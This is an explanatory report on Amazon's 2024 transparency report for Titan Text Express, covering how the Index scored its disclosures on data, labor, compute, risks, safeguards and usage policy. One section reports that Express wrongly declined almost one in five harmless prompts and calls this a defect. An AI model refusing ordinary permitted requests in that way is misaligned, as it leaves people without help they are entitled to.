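# Amazon's Transparency Report on Titan Text Express for the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index

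## What was Amazon asked to report, and how were its answers scored?

In May 2024, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT gave Amazon 41 points out of 100 for what it had made public about one of its language models, Titan Text Express. Of the 14 developers they scored, only the startup Adept scored lower.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index) awards AI developers points for what they publicly disclose about their foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Each point depends on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the developer discloses what hardware it trained the model on, or what it forbids customers to do with it. The Index does not score the model's quality, so a mediocre or even dangerous model could score well if its developer documented it fully.

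Amazon answered the 100 questions itself in early 2024. The researchers then published Amazon's transparency report, which lists each answer with its score and any reason they gave for that score.

### The model

Titan Text Express accepts and produces only text. Customers use it through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Bedrock also offers models from other companies, such as Anthropic and Meta. Amazon does not release the weights of Titan Text Express, the learned numbers that make up the model.

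AWS announced Bedrock and its first two Titan models in April 2023, in a text that the trade news site Datanami reprinted. For some months, only selected customers could try them. On November 29, 2023, AWS (2023) announced the general release of Express and a smaller model, Titan Text Lite, in Bedrock. AWS built Express mainly for English and recommended it for open-ended writing, chat, and answering questions from documents that a customer's system looks up and adds to the prompt. Express can handle up to 8,000 tokens at a time, including both prompt and answer. A token is about six characters in the Titan models, according to AWS's *Amazon Titan Text Premier* (2025), so the limit is about 48,000 characters.

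It is unclear whether Amazon still sells the model. In May 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* listed models being withdrawn from Bedrock, and Express was not among them. But that list excludes both active and fully retired models, so Express could be either. By November 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* had a second table, for retired models, which also omitted Express. That would suggest the model was still on sale if the table were complete, but it does not seem to be, because it also omitted Titan Image Generator G1 v2, which was due for withdrawal on June 30, 2026. An undated user guide, AWS's *Amazon Titan Text models*, still names Express. The only Titan text model with a published end date is Titan Text Large, a separate product, whose date was October 27, 2025. AWS tells customers to query Bedrock for a model's current state.

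### The Index and its 100 questions

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) calls the questions indicators and sorts them into three groups. The 32 upstream indicators cover the training data, the people paid to write or label some of it, and the computing power, energy and methods used to build the model. The 33 model indicators cover the model itself, including its size, architecture, capabilities and risks, and the measures its developer took against those risks. The 35 downstream indicators cover how the developer distributes the model and handles user data, what its usage policy allows, and how the model affects the people and markets it reaches.

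Each indicator is worth one point, so disclosing data workers' wages counts as much as describing a channel for customer feedback. This equal weighting matters when interpreting Amazon's total because the company earned only 3 of the 32 upstream points but 38 of the other 68.

For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers followed a fixed protocol to search the internet for each company's public documents, then scored what they found. For 2024 they kept the indicators and the standard for earning each point but asked the developers to write the answers. Bommasani and colleagues give several reasons for the change. A search can miss relevant information, and a document written for another purpose may address an indicator only indirectly, so the scorer has to guess. Searching also takes a lot of work and doesn't prompt companies to publish anything new. If a developer released information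 during the 2024 process, its report marks that information as a new disclosure. The average developer had new disclosures on 16.6 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the summary on the website of the Stanford center behind the project.

There is an awkward side to the change, which the researchers raise in a footnote. If a company can point to a public document that a careful search would have missed, it is not obvious that the public was really informed. The 2024 rules give the company the point anyway. So when a score rises between 2023 and 2024, part of the rise may reflect better finding rather than more telling. (The two editions do at least share their indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) introduced new ones.)

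*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), by the same researchers, proposes that developers publish regular, standardized reports, with the Index's 100 indicators as the template. It notes that the G7's voluntary code of conduct and the White House's voluntary commitments on AI both call on developers to publish transparency reports. Amazon had joined the White House commitments in July 2023, so it had already agreed in principle to publish such a report when the researchers asked for one about six months later.

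### From invitation to publication

In December 2023 and January 2024, the researchers wrote to the leadership of 19 companies. Fourteen agreed to take part, while 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI did not. Those five received no score, so Amazon's position near the bottom is relative only to the other participants.

Each developer then chose a flagship model, the single model on which the researchers would score it. Developers were told to weigh resources spent, capability, and effect on society. Amazon chose Titan Text Express, the more capable of the two Titan text models it had released in November 2023. Developers submitted their reports in February 2024. Amazon didn't release a stronger model, Titan Text Premier, until May 2024, the month the results came out.

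In March, two researchers separately scored all 1,400 answers. They agreed on 85.3% and settled the other 206 by discussion. That is an average of about 15 disputed indicators per developer, but Bommasani and colleagues give no separate figure for Amazon. They had expected that getting answers directly from developers would make scoring less subjective, but the agreement rate was almost the same as in 2023 (85.2%). Both scorers belonged to the team that runs the Index, and the team says that later editions may bring in outsiders.

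In April each developer received its scores and could contest them. Over several weeks of emails and video calls, companies explained their answers or released more information to gain points. The 2023 edition had allowed two weeks for this. Each company then checked its final report and approved its publication.

The report is partly a negotiated text, not an outside audit. The researchers judged what Amazon told them and had no access to its training runs or internal files. Amazon saw its zeros before the public did and had weeks to address them. Where a zero remained, Amazon either could not supply the missing information, did not think the point worth the trouble, or preferred to keep the matter private, but the score alone does not show which.

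### What earned a point

Each indicator scores 1 if the disclosure meets a written standard and 0 if it does not or if the answer is blank. The scorers usually gave a 1 in borderline cases, so strict marking probably doesn't explain many of Amazon's 59 zeros.

The disclosure also has to be explicit, and a plain statement that the developer did *not* do something can earn the point. Bommasani and colleagues report that several developers that release their model weights openly lost points on model-level risk mitigations, the changes a developer makes to a model to reduce harm, because they never said they had applied none. On data labor, the average score rose from 17% to 50% between the two editions, in large part because more developers, including Microsoft and Mistral, disclosed that they used no data workers from outside their own organizations. These developers had no wages or contracts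 to report, and they earned the points by saying so.

A zero is therefore compatible with good practice, bad practice or no practice. Amazon may well have done some of the things for which it received no point.

Each entry in the report gives the question, the developer's answer, the scoring standard, the score, and the reason for the score. The indicator on data sources is a useful example because Amazon provided some information for it.

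- **Question.** Does the developer disclose the sources of all the data it used to build the model?
- **Answer.** Amazon's public statement on the subject names three kinds of source for the Titan models: data licensed from third parties, open-source datasets, and publicly available data "where appropriate".
- **Standard.** The developer must break its sources down in a way a reader can follow, for instance by naming websites, databases or suppliers. A general label such as "licensed data" is too little.
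- **Score.** 0.
- **Reason.** The statement gives categories. Nobody could use it to identify a single dataset or supplier, or to work out how much of the data falls under each heading.

The published totals confirm that Amazon scored zero on the ten data indicators. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Amazon gained one point on data labor and two on methods between the two editions. Those account for all three of its upstream points.

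The statement is true, and its three categories give the public more information than a blank answer would, but the all-or-nothing scoring gives both a 0. The reports make up for this a little by printing each answer next to its score, which shows where a developer disclosed something useful that still fell short. Anyone who reads only the total score will miss this.

### The two documents behind the answers

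Amazon based most of its answers on material it had already published, especially two documents from the autumn of 2023.

One is the AI Service Card for Titan Text. Service cards are Amazon's version of model cards, which publicly describe what a model is for and how it performs. AWS (2022) introduced them on November 30, 2022, with cards for three older services, one each for matching faces, reading identity documents and transcribing speech. The Titan Text card came a year later. In October 2023 Amazon described the card as still in development. On November 29, the day Express went on general release, a user's post on AWS's community site, *AWS AI Service Cards* (2023), already pointed readers to it. A user's post is weak evidence for the card's release date, though the timing is plausible.

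The card for the later sibling, Titan Text Premier, is probably a good guide to what the Titan Text card contains, because AWS seems to reuse text from card to card. The Premier card's date line refers to Titan Image Generator, and one of its worked examples, a catalog description for a box of trash bags, is for Titan Text Express. The card covers intended uses, limitations, the design of the service, and advice on deployment. AWS warns that a fluent answer can be wrong, and gives the example that a Titan model may say there are eight integers bigger than -1 and smaller than -10. AWS also declines to give a cutoff date for the training data, and it tells customers to test the model on their own material because results depend on the task.

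The document is plainly meant for customers deciding whether to build on the model. They need to know about its uses, limits, safety filters and test results, which the model and downstream indicators cover. The document gives far less space to how the model was built, and it describes the training data in part of one sentence, with much the same categories as in the worked example above. Amazon did much better on the last 68 questions than on the first 32, as would be expected of a company answering from a document like this.

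The other document is Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its submission to the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It answers set questions about safety policy under several headings, including model evaluation and red teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), security controls, monitoring for misuse, and data input controls. The statement on data sources appears under data input controls. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, holds a copy and dates it to October 2023.

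When Amazon wrote the submission, Titan Text was still in limited preview, and Express was some weeks from general release. Amazon was describing its practice for the Titan models as a family, to a government that had asked about safety in general terms, whereas the Index asked about one model. The statement that AWS reviews datasets "for possible bias, toxicity, legal, and other quality considerations" may hold for Express as much as for any other Titan model, but it gives no detail about what that review found or removed in Express's data.

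## What did Amazon disclose about the data, labor and compute behind the model?

Amazon earned its three upstream points by disclosing the stages of training, the aim of each stage, and where it used human labor on the data.

| Indicators | What a developer has to disclose | Amazon's points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Size, sources, creators, selection, filtering, copyright, licenses, personal information | 0 of 10 |
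| Data labor | Where people worked on the data, who employed them and where, their pay, instructions and protections | 1 of 7 |
| Data access | Whether outsiders can search or obtain the data | 0 of 2 |
| Compute | Computing power, time, hardware, energy, environmental effects | 0 of 7 |
| Methods | Training stages, their aims, the software used | 2 of 4 |
| Data mitigations | Steps to limit personal and copyrighted material in the data | 0 of 2 |

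Bommasani and colleagues report that the 14 developers in the 2024 index earned on average 34% of the data points and 7% of the data access points, but about half of the points for data labor and compute. Amazon therefore stands out more for leaving its compute answers blank than for withholding information about its data.

### Training data

Amazon answered the questions about filtering, copyright and licenses with its summit statement about three kinds of data source and AWS's review of the datasets. The statement met none of the three standards, for a different reason in each case.

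To earn the filtering point, a developer has to describe how it filters out harmful content. Amazon mentioned reviewing data for toxicity but didn't mention a filter. It didn't say whether the review used a list of banned words, a program trained to spot abuse, or human readers, or whether it removed any toxic content it found.

To earn the copyright point, a developer has to give the copyright status of identifiable parts of the data. "Publicly available" is not a copyright status, since a newspaper usually still holds the copyright to an article that anyone can read for free online. Amazon missed the license point for similar reasons. It did not give the terms on which it had licensed data, and open-source datasets come under many different licenses, some of which forbid commercial use. The only developer to earn either point was the group behind the code-writing model StarCoder (BigCode,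 Hugging Face and ServiceNow).

The list of sources also seems to be incomplete. Elsewhere in its submission to the British summit, Amazon wrote that it trains and tests the Titan Text models with synthetic data, which it creates itself, to reduce bias, but it did not say how much it uses. On an undated web page, *Amazon Model Training & Privacy*, AWS also lists "proprietary" data without explaining what that means. The page probably covers Titan, since its address for privacy requests contains "titan". AWS writes there that the personal information it processes in training is generally "incidentally included in datasets", and that it has safeguards, which it does not name, to limit the effects.

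The two data access indicators require actual access to the data, so a company that openly refuses access gets no points for them. In the summit submission, Amazon called its training data "confidential AWS information".

### Training stages and human labor

Amazon earned its two methods points by describing a standard sequence of training.

- **Pretraining.** The developer trains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions.
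- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The developer collects example requests with good answers, and adjusts the model's weights so that it produces similar answers.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback.** People compare different answers to the same request. The developer uses their choices to train a scoring program, then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher.

AWS describes these stages in almost the same way for later models. According to the service card *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), AWS pretrains that newer model on data from various sources, then uses the other two methods to bring it closer to its "design goals". The summit submission is slightly more specific about Titan's last stage, which Amazon used particularly to discourage outputs that create safety risks.

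These points were fairly easy to earn. The aim of each training stage was the only upstream indicator among the 20 on which developers did best. Amazon missed the other two methods points, which cover the software a developer used or depended on.

Amazon earned the data labor point for disclosing at which steps people work on the data, probably in part because it uses human feedback. It earned nothing for the other six indicators, which cover the workers' employers, locations, pay, instructions and protections, and any outside firms involved. The German company Aleph Alpha gave a short but useful answer, stating that its data workers were all its own employees, worked in Germany, and had the protections of German labor law. Readers of Amazon's report can't tell whether the people who judged Titan's answers were salaried staff in Seattle or contractors abroad paid by the task.

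Stability AI was the only developer that disclosed both that it used outside data workers and what it paid them. Several others gave general assurances, such as that they paid more than the local minimum wage, and received no point.

### Compute

Compute is the processing power that a developer uses to train a model. The Index has seven indicators for it:

1. the total amount of computation;
2. how long development took;
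3. the type and number of chips;
4. who owned them;
5. the energy used;
6. the carbon emissions;
7. any wider environmental effects.

Amazon left all seven blank, including the question of ownership, which a company that rents out computers for a living could presumably have answered.

Writer, a much smaller company that sells language models to businesses, answered most of them. It trained its models on its own cluster of 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days. Training took 8.2 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. Writer reported that this used 812 megawatt-hours of energy, roughly what 75 American homes use in a year, and emitted 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

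Outsiders can check Writer's figures against each other, but Amazon's report has no figures to compare, so they couldn't catch a similar error there. One of Writer's figures looks wrong. Writer also gave a total of 910,000 chip-hours, but 1,024 chips running for 74 days make about 1.8 million. The larger number fits the other figures better. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Writer's chips would have run at about 40% of that maximum over 1.8 million hours, which is ordinary, but would have had to reach 80% over 910,000 hours, which is hard to believe. Writer probably reported half the true number of chip-hours.

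Other developers also became more open about compute. The average score on the compute indicators rose from 17% in the 2023 edition to 51% in the 2024 edition, and six companies released new information on the amount of computation.

### The model's basic features

Amazon was much more open about what kind of model Titan Text Express is. It earned five of the six points for basic facts about the model, which are part of the index's model group, not its upstream group. These facts include the model's text-only input and output and its decoder-only transformer design. A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A decoder-only transformer writes its answer one token at a time, using the prompt and the tokens it has already written to choose the next one.

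The missing fact is size, the number of adjustable weights (parameters) in the model. Size matters partly because of a common rule of thumb for this kind of model:

training compute in FLOPs ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Anyone who knows two of these quantities can estimate the third. Amazon withheld all three, so outsiders can't tell whether Express is a small model trained on a lot of text or a larger one trained on less. They also can't make a decent guess at the cost of training it or the energy used.

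### The dispute over disclosure

Legal risk is the reason most often given for withholding information about data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer may face liability if its data contains copyrighted, private or illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse. A full list of sources would make it much easier for plaintiffs to prepare a case. Matulionyte (2026), in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, counts more than forty legal actions against AI producers in the United States alone.

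Companies may also keep training data confidential for competitive reasons. A brief for Virginia's legislature, JCOTS's *AI Training Data Transparency*, describes assembling training data as "sometimes commercially competitive and sensitive". Security is another possible reason. In the questionnaire that Amazon answered for the Bletchley summit, the British government warned that people could misuse training data and details of infrastructure, and asked companies how they protected this information. Amazon did not explain in its submission why it treats its data as confidential, so any of these reasons might apply.

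People who want disclosure often start from the same legal risk. Matulionyte argues that copyright holders need to know whether and how developers use their work in training. Without knowing this, they can hardly object, sue or ask for payment. Secrecy protects developers because it keeps copyright holders from finding out, so the legal argument for secrecy is only as strong as the developer's right to use the material.

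Customers also have an interest in disclosure. A committee analysis for the California Assembly argued that it would let Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy. Businesses that build on a model need to know the licenses of its training data to comply with them.

Legal risk from copyright might explain many of Amazon's zeros on data. It is a much weaker explanation for the zeros on labor and compute, since wage rates and electricity use don't reveal whether a model was trained on copyrighted books. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that disclosing environmental impact could also bring legal liability, and a rival might use compute figures to estimate a model's cost. But the company Writer published its figures despite having the same concerns.

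### Later disclosures required by law

Since 2024, laws in California and the European Union have required disclosure of some of the information that Amazon withheld. Neither law has yet led to a training-data summary for Titan.

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) gives January 1, 2026 as the deadline for developers to publish documentation of their training data. This must include a high-level summary of the datasets, with their sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, according to the National Law Review, so Express falls within its dates.

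Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a web page on these topics, *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, which does not mention the California law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares the summaries that policymakers want to nutrition labels, which describe individual products. AWS's page instead covers all of its generative AI services together and does not name Titan or any dataset. It says the data "could range from thousands to trillions of data points", a range that fits nearly any dataset. Unlike the 2023 statement, the page explicitly mentions web-crawled data and acknowledges that AWS's datasets may contain "rights-protected material" and personal information. But because each item is qualified with "may", a reader can't tell whether any of it applies to Express.

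The EU's AI Act requires more disclosure. Under Article 53(1)(d), providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using an official template. The rule has applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that one aim of the rule is to help people exercise their copyright and personal data rights.

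As late as May 2026, the service card for Nova 2 Lite, a model in the Nova family that followed Titan, had much the same sentence on data sources as the Titan card. By July 27, six days before enforcement of the EU law began, Amazon had added a summary based on the EU template. The timing suggests that the law prompted a disclosure that the voluntary index had not.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries for transparency (whether they are clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand the information). AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) gives Amazon's summary a C+ on both. The summary doesn't list the large public datasets Amazon used, and the lab found many of its descriptions too general. But in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a table of all the summaries it has graded, OpenAI,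 Google, Anthropic and Meta do no better on transparency and worse on usefulness. In August 2026, the lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them.

The EU summary of Nova 2 Lite's training content reveals little about Titan Text Express, because Nova 2 Lite is a later model that also handles images and video, and Amazon may have trained it on quite different data. The summary also doesn't cover compute. According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* for the 2025 edition of the Index, Amazon named the types of chip behind its Nova models but not their number, and again withheld the amount of computation.

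In early December 2026 the lab listed another Amazon model, Nova 2 Sonic, among 46 models that should have a summary but seemed to lack one. Titan was not on that list. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so if Amazon still offers Express there, it may yet publish a summary.

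## What did Amazon disclose about the model's risks, safeguards and usage policy?

Amazon earned seven of the eight points for disclosing what Titan Text Express can do and what it gets wrong, but only three of the seven for disclosing its risks and one of the five for disclosing how Amazon mitigates them.

Amazon reported the model's results on public benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that anyone can download and run. Developers scored 89% on average for disclosing capabilities, according to Bommasani and colleagues, who point out that such disclosure makes a model more appealing to customers. Even public results need some care, because a benchmark's design can affect a model's score. In its card for the later model Titan Text Premier, AWS notes that HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford, makes assumptions about the format of an answer, such as where line breaks go.

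Amazon illustrated the model's limitations with a counting error, in which the model answers that there are seven integers from 1 to 10. The correct answer is ten, or eight if 1 and 10 are excluded. The Premier card gives a similar example, in which a Titan model may answer a question about a person whose name AWS invented by describing a Swedish artist and designer. Titan models don't attach a confidence score to their answers, so customers have to catch such errors themselves.

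### Risks and test results

The Index separates unintentional harm, such as a biased answer to an ordinary question, from intentional harm, where someone deliberately misuses the model. Bommasani and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 developers described their model's risks and 8 demonstrated them with examples, but only 5 earned the point for evaluating unintentional harm and only 4 earned the one for intentional harm. Amazon earned neither evaluation point, although it had published test results.

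The main results come from a test of how often the models produce harmful answers and how often they refuse harmless requests. AWS later published both rates for Premier.

| Model | Harmful responses | Harmless prompts wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Titan Text Lite | 0.41% | 21.00% |
| Titan Text Express | 0.14% | 19.65% |
| Titan Text Premier | 0.68% | 2.1% |

Express's rate of one harmful response in about 700 looks excellent, but it did badly in the second column, declining almost one harmless prompt in five. That column matters just as much, because a model that refused every request would give no harmful responses. Refusing so many harmless prompts would be a serious defect in a customer service chatbot, unless AWS deliberately chose ones that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

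Premier produced harmful responses nearly five times as often as Express, but wrongly declined only about a ninth as many harmless prompts. I read this as the trade-off AWS acknowledges in the Premier card, that pushing a model too far towards harmlessness can make it less helpful. That reading would be too generous if the test changed between the two cards, and AWS gives no way to rule that out.

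Amazon also had people rate the models' answers, and reported an average satisfaction of 88% with their harmlessness. This is hard to reconcile with a harmful response rate of 0.14%, and Amazon did not explain the difference. The raters may have seen more difficult prompts, or disliked answers that the automated test would have passed.

Amazon keeps the test prompts private, so outsiders can't check the harmfulness figures or tell whether a low rate means that the model is safe or that the test was easy. They also can't run the same prompts on other companies' models to see whether 0.14% is unusually good.

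It is unclear what the percentage is a percentage of. In the Premier card, AWS describes an automated test that mixes harmless prompts with adversarial ones meant to draw out violence, sexual content, insults and other harmful material, but it does not give the proportions. If the percentage is the share of all responses that were harmful, and most of the prompts were harmless, the rate on adversarial prompts would be considerably higher.

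The comparison also depends on the number of prompts. If Express gave one harmful response in 714 prompts, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.8%, a range that includes the results for both Lite and Premier. If it gave 14 in 10,000, the range would narrow to roughly 0.08% to 0.23%, and Express would look clearly safer than the other two on this test.

The scorers did not accept these results as multiple rigorous evaluations of intentional harm, so Amazon got a 0. That seems fair, because the test combines very different kinds of harm into one rate. A reader can't tell whether the model is worse at resisting requests for threats than requests for sexual content. Without the prompts, readers also have little basis for calling the test rigorous.

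Amazon's disclosures on this point improved only partly in later years. In its report for the 2025 edition of the Index, published by Stanford CRFM, Amazon said that a private test set for its Nova models had about 2,400 samples, but reported only that the models responded safely to more than 90% of the harmful prompts. It again withheld the prompts and code needed to repeat its risk evaluations.

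### An inconsistent score

Amazon's scores for unintentional harm are hard to reconcile. It received a 0 for evaluating this kind of harm, with no reason given, but a 1 for making the evaluation reproducible by outsiders.

The scorers may have thought that Amazon's tests were repeatable but too narrow to count as an evaluation. Public datasets would make such tests repeatable, and the Premier card includes results for two, BBQ and CivilComments. BBQ is a set of questions about nine characteristics, including age, race and religion. A model that consistently answers "girl" when asked who is bad at math gets a bias score closer to +100%, and a neutral model gets zero. AWS reports that Premier had a bias score of 4.6% on the ambiguous questions and 91% accuracy overall. CivilComments contains online comments that people have labeled for toxicity. Premier's accuracy on it was 72%, which AWS presents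 as good performance even though the model got more than a quarter of the comments wrong.

The inconsistency could also be a clerical mistake. Correcting either score would move Amazon's total by one point, to 42 or 40, and leave it second from the bottom. The inconsistency remained even though two researchers scored the report and Amazon approved it.

### Safeguards

Besides training the model with human feedback, Amazon runs filters on the text going into and out of it. In the Premier card, AWS sets out what happens to a request:

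1. The service receives the customer's prompt.
2. It filters the prompt for safety and fairness.
3. It adds any material the customer has asked for, such as passages from a document library.
4. The model generates an answer.
5. The service filters the answer.
6. The customer receives the result.

Amazon gave examples of the model refusing unsafe requests. The Premier card has such examples, including one in which the model responds to a request for bomb-making instructions with an apology and a statement that it can't provide the information. The scorers accepted Amazon's refusal examples as a demonstration of the model's risks but not of its mitigations.

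The two scores seem the wrong way round at first, because a refusal is better evidence of a safeguard than of a danger. There is a reasonable case for the second score, because the mitigation indicators concern changes to the model itself, and a reader who sees only a refusal can't tell whether the model learned to refuse or a filter stopped the request. Showing how the model responded to the same prompt before and after safety training would be more useful. The first score is harder to defend. The request shows what a malicious user might want, but the refusal doesn't show the model doing anything harmful.

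Amazon also did not show how much its mitigations helped. The closest it came was AWS's statement in the Premier card that each round of red teaming and mitigation cut "highly undesired completions" by 3.5% on average. The card gives neither the starting rate nor the number of rounds. If each round removed 3.5% of the remaining undesired completions, ten rounds would remove about 30% of the original number. The improvement could be much larger if AWS meant percentage points.

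Few developers did well on mitigations, and the average score was 31%. Stanford CRFM's report on Amazon for the 2025 edition of the index says the company was still withholding evidence of its mitigations' effect.

### The decision to release the model

Amazon left blank the indicator on release decisions, which covers how a developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Amazon had commented on the subject a few months earlier.

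The UK government's questionnaire for the Bletchley summit covered nine areas of safety. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists responsible capability scaling first, a framework for managing risk as models become more capable. The government specifically wanted to know when a company would consider it unsafe to keep deploying a model.

In its reply, Amazon said that it compares a model's risks with a baseline. For example, it considers whether the model would make a malicious person more likely to cause harm, or make the harm more severe, than internet access alone would. It bases this judgment on threat modeling (working out who might attack or misuse a system, and how), red teaming and an analysis of likely uses. Amazon concluded that the Titan models "do not pose added safety risks" over such a baseline.

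Amazon did not publish the results behind that conclusion, though it may well be right for Express. It also did not describe any result that would have led it to delay or cancel a release. The comparison with the internet is a poor guide to unintentional harm, because a chatbot's biased advice can hurt someone who never wanted to misuse it, regardless of what malicious people can find online.

AWS makes a narrower claim in the Premier card, where it says it sees "no indications" that Titan Text models increase access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats beyond what internet searches, scientific articles and paid experts already provide. Including paid experts makes the test easier to pass, since few people who might misuse a chatbot can hire a weapons expert.

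Amazon later made more specific commitments. In May 2024, it joined 16 technology companies in a pledge to stop developing AI systems that crossed certain risk thresholds, according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* (2024). Amazon then defined "Critical Capability Thresholds" in its Frontier Model Safety Framework. These are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm to public safety and would need appropriate safeguards. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon earned a point for them in the 2025 edition of the index, but they don't explain how it decided to release Express in 2023.

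### Usage policy and enforcement

Amazon earned four of the five points (80%) for usage policy, which covers what people may do with the model, compared with an average of 57%. It earned all three points (100%) for model behavior policy, which covers what the model may output, compared with an average of 69%. Bommasani and colleagues call these points relatively easy to earn, because a company mostly has to state whether it has a policy and how it enforces it.

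The rules for Express are in AWS's general policies on acceptable use and responsible AI. Amazon's Index report and its submission to the British summit together describe the following process.

- **Prohibited uses.** AWS tells customers what they may not do with its services. They must also give AWS information about how they use its AI services if it asks.
- **Automated checks.** Programs called classifiers examine prompts and answers for harmful content, such as incitement to violence. They assign a type of harm and a level of confidence, and filters can block a request or an answer that breaks the rules.
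- **Patterns of misuse.** AWS uses the classifiers' results to look for repeated violations by the same customer.
- **Requests for information.** If AWS suspects a violation, it may ask the customer about its use of Bedrock and its compliance with the rules.
- **Notice and suspension.** AWS may notify the customer and suspend its access to Bedrock. Amazon takes into account how serious the violation is, whether it has happened before, whether the customer cooperates, and whether the customer has its own measures against misuse.

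Amazon did not disclose any way for customers to appeal a suspension. Its answer to the question about appeals repeats unrelated text about model behavior. The omission matters because the customer is usually a business, and a suspension over one user's prompt could shut down a product for everyone who relies on it.

An appeal might also be difficult. AWS wrote that it did not store prompts or answers and that no person reviewed them, so its staff could not go back and read the text that a classifier had flagged. A customer that wanted to contest a decision would need its own logs of prompts and answers, which Bedrock lets customers keep.

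The process had changed little by November 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS sends requests for information to the email address on the customer's account and may suspend customers who don't respond. AWS still doesn't describe an appeals process, though it invites customers with questions to contact support.

The scorers seem to have been generous on model behavior. One of the three points was for explaining how the usage and behavior policies work together. Bommasani and colleagues quote Amazon's explanation, which covers automated abuse detection, requests for information and suspension, all ways to enforce rules on customers. It hardly covers the model's own behavior, such as what happens when a customer asks for something that the usage policy permits but the model refuses to write.

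### Customer data

AWS promises not to store or review the prompts that customers send to Titan through Bedrock, or the answers they receive. It also promises not to use them to train its models or to share them with other customers.

AWS has since made exceptions for some other companies' models. It now keeps all prompts and answers for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers. AWS staff may review any that a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only flagged prompts and answers. Titan is not among these exceptions, so the earlier promise still seems to apply to it.

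AWS also protects customers against some of the legal risk created by its secrecy about training data. In the Premier card, AWS offers uncapped coverage for claims that the output of any generally available Titan model infringes someone's intellectual property. A customer can't check whether Amazon had permission to use a particular book, but it has some protection if the author sues over the model's output, though this arrangement doesn't benefit the author.

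These assurances fall within a group of 27 model and downstream indicators on which Amazon earned 15 points. The group also covers access to the model, distribution, updates, feedback and documentation.

### Real-world impact

Amazon earned none of the seven points for disclosing the model's impact on the world. Other developers also did poorly, averaging 15%. No developer earned a point for disclosing the market sectors or individuals its model affects, usage reports, or statistics on where people use it. At least one developer earned each of the other three points.

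Some of this information is hard for Amazon to collect. If a bank uses Express to draft letters, Amazon may not know how many people receive them or whether any cause harm. Bommasani and colleagues report that developers generally depend on the businesses using their models to provide such information. Amazon's promise not to read prompts also limits what the company can learn, and publishing details about individual customers could breach their confidentiality.

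But Amazon could publish some figures without reading customers' prompts. It charges customers by the amount of text they process, so it must know how heavily they use Express. It could release monthly totals, or a rough breakdown by country based on customers' billing addresses. In its Stanford CRFM report for the 2025 edition, Amazon confirmed that it did not disclose usage or geographic statistics for its Nova models. It pointed instead to a list of reference customers on its website, which doesn't show how much any of them use the models.

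## How did Amazon's score compare, and what does the number measure?

Amazon scored 41 points, 17 below the average of 58. The table gives the 2024 totals for all 14 developers and the 2023 scores for the eight that appear in both editions.

| Developer | Flagship model in 2024 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow | StarCoder | 53 | 85 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 |
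| Aleph Alpha | Luminous Supreme | – | 75 |
| IBM | Granite | – | 64 |
| Microsoft | Phi-2 | – | 62 |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | 54 | 60 |
| Stability AI | Stable Video Diffusion | 47 | 58 |
| Writer | Palmyra-X | – | 56 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | – | 55 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | 36 | 51 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 40 | 47 |
| **Amazon** | **Titan Text Express** | **12** | **41** |
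| Adept | Fuyu-8B | – | 33 |

The 53 in the first row is for an older model, BLOOMZ, which Hugging Face built with a different partner, BigScience.

Amazon scored lower than the other four developers that Bommasani and colleagues class as "Big Tech" (Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft), so being a large company doesn't explain its score.

Chance in the scoring probably doesn't explain Amazon's rank either. If the two scorers had settled their disagreements, about 15 per developer, by tossing a coin, a developer's total would typically have moved by about two points. Amazon scored six points below Google and eight above Adept.

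### Where Amazon lost ground

About 12 of the 17 points come from the upstream indicators.

| Group | Amazon | Average developer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (32) | 3 (9%) | 14.7 (46%) | 11.7 |
| Model (33) | 19 (58%) | 20.1 (61%) | 1.1 |
| Downstream (35) | 19 (54%) | 22.8 (65%) | 3.8 |

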